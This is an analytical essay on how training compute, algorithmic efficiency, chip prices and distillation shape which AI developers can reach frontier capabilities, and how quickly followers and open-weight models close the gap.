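Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted text. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, they found, the loss follows a simple rule:

Loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The proportions of the model mattered far less. Among models with the same number of parameters, loss differed by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

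The rule is empirical, and Kaplan and colleagues note that it must break down eventually, since loss cannot reach zero. It also depends on how a developer spends its compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into a larger model, so a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes GPT-3's size to this advice.

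In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. Kaplan and colleagues had set up every run as if it would last equally long, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

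By the same recipe, OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's compute on a model of about 50 billion parameters and trained it on about a trillion tokens. Better knowledge of how to use compute can therefore replace some of it. But the new recipe did not remove the need for compute. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss as

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from their runs. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms shrink only as the model and its training data grow, and growth in either requires more compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

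### From loss to useful ability

Ten times the compute cuts loss by only 11%, but loss does not measure usefulness, and a modest improvement in each prediction can turn an unreliable system into a useful one. Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 35% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 60%, and at 99% in 90%.

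Lower loss does not improve every ability equally. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, but scored worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. It was also no less likely to produce toxic text. The rule for loss therefore supports the first premise only indirectly. Comparing compute directly with task performance would test it better.

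The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Estimates used by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Ten times the compute therefore adds roughly as much capability as a year of recent progress.

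This gives a rough test of the second premise. With H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, a university with $1 million could buy about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, twice what GPT-3 took. GPT-4.5's final run cost an estimated $370 million at the same hourly price. If the university used equally good methods, its model would score about 38 points lower than GPT-4.5, a gap of nearly three years. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only 15 points behind. The second premise is much stronger when the leader is compared with a university than with a smaller company. These gaps are only a rough guide, because compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain and a single index can't represent every ability.

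### Less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5

The best-known counterexample to the first premise is OpenAI's GPT-5. Until 2025, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

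GPT-4.5 disappointed some observers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, but this does not show that scaling had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a trend through eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which differ in size but came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted for its compute.

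The cheaper way was to spend more on post-training. Pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, had typically used about 100 times as much compute as everything after it. In 2024, developers learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

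One reply is that the compute moved to inference and experiments. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so their users pay for some of the improvement through inference. The new techniques also needed many experiments. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, although both figures rest on projections in the press and are quite uncertain. Inference has also become part of the research. According to a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

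Post-training was also good value partly because developers had spent so little on it. By one estimate, companies could increase its compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then be as expensive as increases in pre-training. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

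The reply works as a defence of the first premise only if "compute" includes all R&D compute and inference. If it means the final training run alone, GPT-5 is good evidence against the premise. GPT-5 is not the only example. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Some of those larger runs produced models that did not clearly beat their rivals. The size of the final run is a poor guide to which model is best. The rise in OpenAI's total spending also includes the cost of discovering and developing the new techniques, among other projects, and someone who already knew the techniques might not have to pay that cost.

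### Cheap ideas

If a new technique can save nine-tenths of the pre-training, a small group with a good idea might compete with a rich company. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the best evidence that new techniques can be developed with little compute. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

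One item on the list is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3 and almost every large language model since. Its inventors' published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. An H100 at 40% utilisation would do the same amount of computation in 28 hours, which would cost $56 at $2 an hour.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and, often, later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. They also exclude techniques that companies keep secret. The computing used to develop each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, not counting innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $1.4 million on the same assumptions. That would still be far less than a frontier training run, but too much for most hobbyists. Barnett adds that researchers with fewer chips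 would probably use them more carefully and look for ideas that need less computing to test, so the trend partly reflects how much computing was available.

Developers need compute as well as ideas, because some ideas are worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a 2023 method would need only 1/22,000 of the compute to match the performance of a 2012 method.

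They first took a small Transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total gain below 100 times, far below 22,000.

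Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Projecting these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following gains.

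| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Other innovations counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes help more when training uses more compute, and they account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a developer training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that a decade of Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, would have brought. Much of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore have come from applying a few methods with ever more compute.

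This finding is evidence against the claim that ideas can replace compute, but less strongly than the figures suggest. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's, so the gains at 2023 scale are extrapolated from much smaller models. Researchers have also put less effort into tuning large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The comparison stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Companies that plan to train large models will also look for methods that suit large models, which may explain part of the pattern, so past results do not show that every good method has to favour scale.

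Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation of this kind may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test, so a poor developer might discard an idea that a rich one would recognise as valuable. The Transformer's advantage, though, was already clear in inexpensive experiments. Epoch AI nevertheless points out that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of compute. Those companies also hire many of the best researchers, so their record does not show how much of their success came from compute.

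### Whether compute limits research done by AI

AI systems now do some of this research themselves. If research work became almost free, a developer with few chips might make up for the shortage with better thinking. Careful thought can sometimes show that a small experiment will answer a question as well as a large one. But sometimes the only way to find out whether an idea works is to train a large model.

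In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and research compute can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and abundant AI systems doing research could keep making progress with the same chips. They are complements if it is below 1, and a shortage of chips would eventually limit progress.

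The paper's two models gave opposite answers. The first measures raw computing and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that compute is easy to replace. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought cannot make up for missing experiments at all. The results differ because the price of a single operation fell, while the largest AI models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

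The data cannot settle which model is right, since they are only 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from press reports about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that both results could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. Later work has not resolved the question. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, treats it as the main empirical uncertainty about whether such systems could keep improving without more resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that self-improvement could fizzle out or that the resources needed to sustain it could grow explosively.

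Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. They estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more compute, or an equal gain in efficiency, and they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. Each additional point must therefore make research about 15% more productive to provide the efficiency gain needed for the next one. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, so AI's contribution is not yet large enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

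Smaller tests of today's AI agents give mixed evidence on whether more compute improves their research. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that an improved agent did steadily better on machine-learning tasks as it received more compute, and that running one experiment at a time on a single chip had badly slowed earlier agents. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and found no association between the compute they used and their results. Agents did better when they made progress early and kept their search focused. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents had to divide a limited budget between experiments on training language models. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse despite using much of its own.

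Poor judgement may limit these agents before a lack of chips does. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes agents that used up their budget repeatedly fixing the same bugs, and reports large gains from redesigning the agents without changing the underlying language model. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. If reasoning alone cannot separate them, someone has to run experiments. Better judgement would reduce wasted experiments, but it might leave compute as the main limit. None of these tests involved research on the scale of a frontier model, where that limit would matter most.

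### The brain as proof of a cheaper method

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3.5 megawatt-hours over its first 20 years. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, and training Grok 4 an estimated 310,000. The brain also learns from a tiny fraction of the text that GPT-3 needed. Human intelligence therefore shows that general ability does not inherently require a data centre. Steven Byrnes, who has written about the computing needs of brain-like AI, expects one gaming computer to be enough to run human-level AI.

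Comparing energy use exaggerates the difference because brains and chips are different hardware. A single H100 can draw 700 watts, so even a computer that copied the brain's method might use much more power than a brain. The number of operations is a better comparison, although nobody knows how many the brain performs. If it did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100, 20 years of learning would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is twice GPT-3's training compute, and renting the chips to do it at 40% utilisation would cost about $0.9 million. If the brain did a hundred times as many operations, the cost would be about $90 million, which is still well below the estimate for GPT-4.5.

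*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) judged that the complexity of frontier models was already approaching the best estimates for the brain's networks. If so, current models may not be held back by their size, either. They may instead need a better way of learning, which a developer could not get just by buying more chips.

The usual reply is that a method can exist without anyone finding it soon. Researchers have known for decades that the brain is efficient but have not worked out how to reproduce the way it learns. A newborn's brain also starts with a structure that evolution produced over hundreds of millions of years, and the 20-watt figure does not include the energy used in that process. Engineers might find a method more quickly than evolution did, or they might need many expensive experiments to find one at all.

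This reply is convincing about timing, but anyone who makes it concedes that a cheap method is possible. The brain shows that human-level intelligence need not be expensive to train under every method, though not when somebody will discover a cheap one. A cheaper method would not necessarily help small developers overtake large ones, because a rich company could use it too, perhaps with a thousand times as much compute. It would matter more to a regulator who hoped that high costs would keep most people from obtaining human-level AI.

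### What the evidence can establish

With current methods, more compute reliably improves a model if the developer uses it well. A better technique can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given result, as reasoning models did, but companies have then used the saved compute, and more, for further improvements. The first premise therefore accurately describes the frontier over the past several years, provided it covers experiments and inference as well as the final training run. The second premise holds for individuals and most universities. For a company that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars, whether it holds depends on how close to the frontier the company needs to be.

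Evidence about current methods cannot show that every other method will be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that a few large changes produced most of the measured progress, with long periods of small refinements between them. Such changes are too rare for anyone to estimate reliably when the next will come or how much compute it will need. If it resembles the Transformer, its first successful test might need only a few chips, and nobody outside the group running it would have reason to notice.

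## Whether the price of a given capability falls fast enough for others to follow

A developer who can't afford to train a frontier model today may be able to afford one just as good as today's in two years, but by then the leaders will have something better. The argument's third premise is that prices fall too slowly for this to matter. The cost of training a frontier model keeps rising, but a follower has to pay only the cost of reaching a fixed capability, which falls as chips and methods improve.

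### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money turns into performance with two functions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys. The outer function, f_a, gives the performance a developer can get from that many operations. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets everyone, including the richest developer, get more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

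Falling training costs can greatly widen access to a given capability. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. But cheaper training doesn't close the gap between rich and poor developers. As long as better performance remains useful, the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and then individuals.

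The gap widens if the leaders also increase their spending, as they have done, or keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. The gap narrows when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader could hardly improve on that by spending another billion dollars, and latecomers can catch up.

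### How fast methods improve

Chip performance per dollar is growing 49% a year. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would take 11.5 years to cut the price of a given capability a hundredfold. How soon others can follow therefore depends mainly on algorithmic efficiency, and researchers disagree widely about how fast it improves.

The best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

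N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are growth rates that they estimated from the data. A model from a later year performs like a larger model from the reference year trained on more text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

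*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead of loss and puts the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The fastest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher chose several levels of capability and, for each, fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median slope was a 16-fold gain a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement was 60-fold.

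Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and finds published estimates with error bars that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives tenfold a year as a best guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks, combined | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
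| Epoch AI | One author's guess for all training | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Pre-training and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Ho and colleagues' data end before reasoning models, which brought an unusually large gain, whereas the MIRI estimate includes them. The MIRI researcher also set out to measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to repeat an old result, which can happen faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy.

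The starting point also matters, because the first developer to reach a new level often does so wastefully. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached a slightly higher score six months later with 5.8 × 10²⁴. That is an 86-fold fall, but much of it may reflect how inefficient Grok 4 was for its size. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a defender of the method pointed out that the gain was still 16- to 26-fold a year at capability levels without such wasteful models. A critic there still considered the result an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

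The answer can also change with the level of performance researchers track. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which studies image-recognition programs, explains that early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. For a hard target, early methods might need almost unlimited compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the improvement.

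Statistical models avoid some of these problems but need their own assumptions. The Epoch AI review's author had assumed in an earlier paper that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that, as a result, the paper's growth rate might be up to nine times too fast. Drawing a line through a few AI models needs fewer assumptions, but with so few points it can give absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

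*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources that put the gain at about three- to fourfold a year. One of them is a guess by Dario Amodei, who has inside knowledge of his own company's methods. A gain of several-fold a year therefore has reasonable support, but nobody has shown that any single figure is right.

### How long a follower has to wait

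Suppose that the first model with some capability costs $500 million to train. If methods improve sixfold a year and the gains from chips and methods multiply, the price falls by 1.49 × 6, or about 8.9-fold, each year. The time until it costs $5 million is

ln(100) ÷ ln(8.9) ≈ 2.1 years

The table below repeats the calculation for other budgets and rates.

| Follower's budget | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 6-fold a year | Wait at 16-fold a year |
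|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| $5 million | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| $500,000 | 4.6 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| $10,000 | 7.2 years | 4.9 years | 3.4 years |

The cost of training frontier models keeps rising while a follower waits. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $500 million to about $7 billion in 2.1 years. The follower with $5 million would then have the old capability, while the leader would be spending 1,400 times as much on a new one.

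These waits are probably underestimates for the smallest budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements in methods help much less in small training runs, so the price of a capability should fall more slowly as the run that produces it shrinks. Some gains may also be counted twice, since much of the improvement in chips came from a switch to less precise number formats, which worked only because developers adapted their software. Chip performance per dollar also improves unevenly. Epoch AI reports that it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. Finally, the table includes only the cost of the final run and assumes the follower already knows how to carry it out.

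### What happened to GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 provides the longest record of how others follow. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model, within about seven months of GPT-3's publication in May 2020, but didn't announce it until a year later. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, the first explicit copy that outside researchers could obtain. BLOOM followed in July 2022, using more than $3 million of computing paid for by French public agencies. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, also set out to reproduce GPT-3, but by February 2022 it had only reached 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

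A rich rival needed months and the research community about two years, while a group without money had still not succeeded. The successful efforts did not depend much on more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimates that OPT-175B took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and BLOOM 3.7 × 10²³, both more than GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. Their developers had newer chips and free software for large training runs, but it mattered more that they had millions of dollars and a reason to spend them. Knowing that the project is worth paying for matters more to such developers than a falling price.

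The price of matching GPT-3 fell for those who waited. Pilz and colleagues note that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of Li's $4.6 million. If the claim was right, the price had fallen about 3.2-fold a year, which is slower than any column of the table implies. Repeating OpenAI's exact run on rented H100s would now cost about $440,000, but there is a cheaper way. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens reaches the same loss with about 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute. On the same chips, that would cost roughly $150,000.

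Even that recipe dates from 2022, and training data have improved since. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the exam questions in MMLU. From such comparisons, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Projecting these rates too far would be a mistake. A threefold gain every year for six years would cut the cost of GPT-3's performance to about $600, but that figure does not account for Gundlach and colleagues' finding about small runs.

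Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 provides another check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores 133 and took less than a sixth of the compute. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, matching GPT-4's score by then would have taken about a nineteenth of GPT-4's compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell roughly fivefold a year, close to the middle of the published estimates. But this is only one pair of models, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

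### How far behind open-weight models are

A person with $10,000 can use a capability before they can afford to train it if somebody else pays for the training and publishes the model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. By contrast, even at the fastest rate in the table, the cost of training a $500 million capability would take more than three years to fall to $10,000.

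Epoch AI measured the lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated samples of the benchmark data. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

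When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* appeared in late 2025, its ten highest-ranked models, including those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, were within about four months' progress of each other.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Earlier that year, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months in tests by Lyptus Research. Three organisations using different tests therefore put the cyber lag at roughly half a year. AISI and Epoch AI differ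 on the trend, since AISI saw the cyber lag shrink while Epoch AI saw the general lag grow slightly.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models, so Epoch AI cannot test and score all of them.

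The largest open-weight models need far more than a home computer to run, but smaller ones catch up only a little later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Why developers with a tenth of the compute stay close

The short lag is surprising because many of these developers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by a speculative estimate. Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much and came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5.

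Ordinary progress explains a good deal of this. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's budget, and both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year. The follower can match today's frontier model once its growing budget and the falling price together make up the factor of ten. If methods improve sixfold a year, that takes

ln(10) ÷ ln(3.5 × 1.49 × 6) ≈ 0.67 years

or about eight months. At threefold it takes ten months, and at 16-fold about six. The measured lag of four to six months is somewhat shorter than most of these.

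The gap in scores gives a similar result. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should score about 15 points lower, but the measured gap is 8 points, as if the leaders had only about 3.4 times as much compute. In its April 2026 essay on poorer developers, Epoch AI considers three ways they might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models.

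Of these, only invention could put a poorer developer ahead. Scarcity gives it a reason to take risks on unusual, efficient designs, whereas a company with much larger training runs loses more if one fails. DeepSeek has produced some notable inventions. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster, if anything.

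Copying is easier to document. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. Simply knowing that a capability is possible helps followers decide where to put their effort.

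Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can offset a tenfold shortage. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research. Leaders also learn from followers, especially from those that publish their models.

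### What distillation adds

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. An early example from 2019, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with only 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. (That figure leaves out what it cost to train BERT.)

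More recent evidence is more mixed. DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family on answers from its reasoning model R1, a process called distillation. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while one of the distilled models has 7 billion in total. The smaller model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. The gap was much wider on the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, where it scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. The saving from distillation therefore depends heavily on the skill, and a company that advertises only the mathematics score can make a distilled model look closer to the original than it is.

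Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Based on such evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, which fits the gap in scores well.

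Followers do not need an enormous amount of data to distil a model. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output. By one estimate, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude.

Distillation has limits even when data are plentiful. Very small models cannot learn to do everything a large one can, and they tend to be weakest at recalling facts. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to build at its own expense.

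### What would happen if access closed

Distillation depends on the leaders selling access to their best models. They could instead keep those models for their own use or offer them only to selected customers, which is one of Epoch AI's reasons for doubting that followers can keep up. This is plausible. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same week that GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open-weight model, impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8.

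Restricted access would slow followers' learning, but it would not stop prices falling or researchers changing jobs. Outsiders would also know less about how far ahead the leaders are. If a leader kept its best model to itself and used it to speed up its own research, it might widen its lead quickly. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small so far but expects it to grow within a few years.

The open-weight lag also depends on a few developers continuing to publish their models, and developers do change their minds. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek's R1. If the best open-weight developers stopped publishing, companies could still follow one another within months, but hobbyists who had been waiting half a year for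 a free model would have to wait years until they could afford to train one.

Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer term. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and export controls restrict what their Chinese rivals can buy, though smuggling and rented computing weaken the restrictions. Epoch AI found a trade pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

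### Relative position and absolute danger

Whether a half-year lag matters depends on what the follower wants to do. In a contest, only the difference between rivals counts. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. A company that is always six months behind may never win such a contest, however good its models become. The third premise is therefore well supported for contests, at least against followers that stay much poorer than the leaders.

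Danger depends on an absolute level. If a model can help an amateur to make a biological weapon, it does not become safer when somebody else trains a better one. Once any developer has reached that level, the access effect brings it within reach of more people every year, and an open-weight release brings it to everyone at once. The third premise fails here unless "in time" means no more than a few months or years. (A law that applies only above a fixed amount of compute has the same problem, because the harmful capability may later need less.)

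The leader's advantage can still protect others if a stronger model can undo the harm a weaker one does. This is most plausible in computer security, where the owner of the best model can find and repair a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and warns that publishing the parameters of a dangerous model creates a risk that nobody can reverse. The advantage may help little in biology, where Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

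Defenders also need time to use what the better model finds. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A stronger model would not have helped those users, because the flaws had already been found and the users were waiting for the update.

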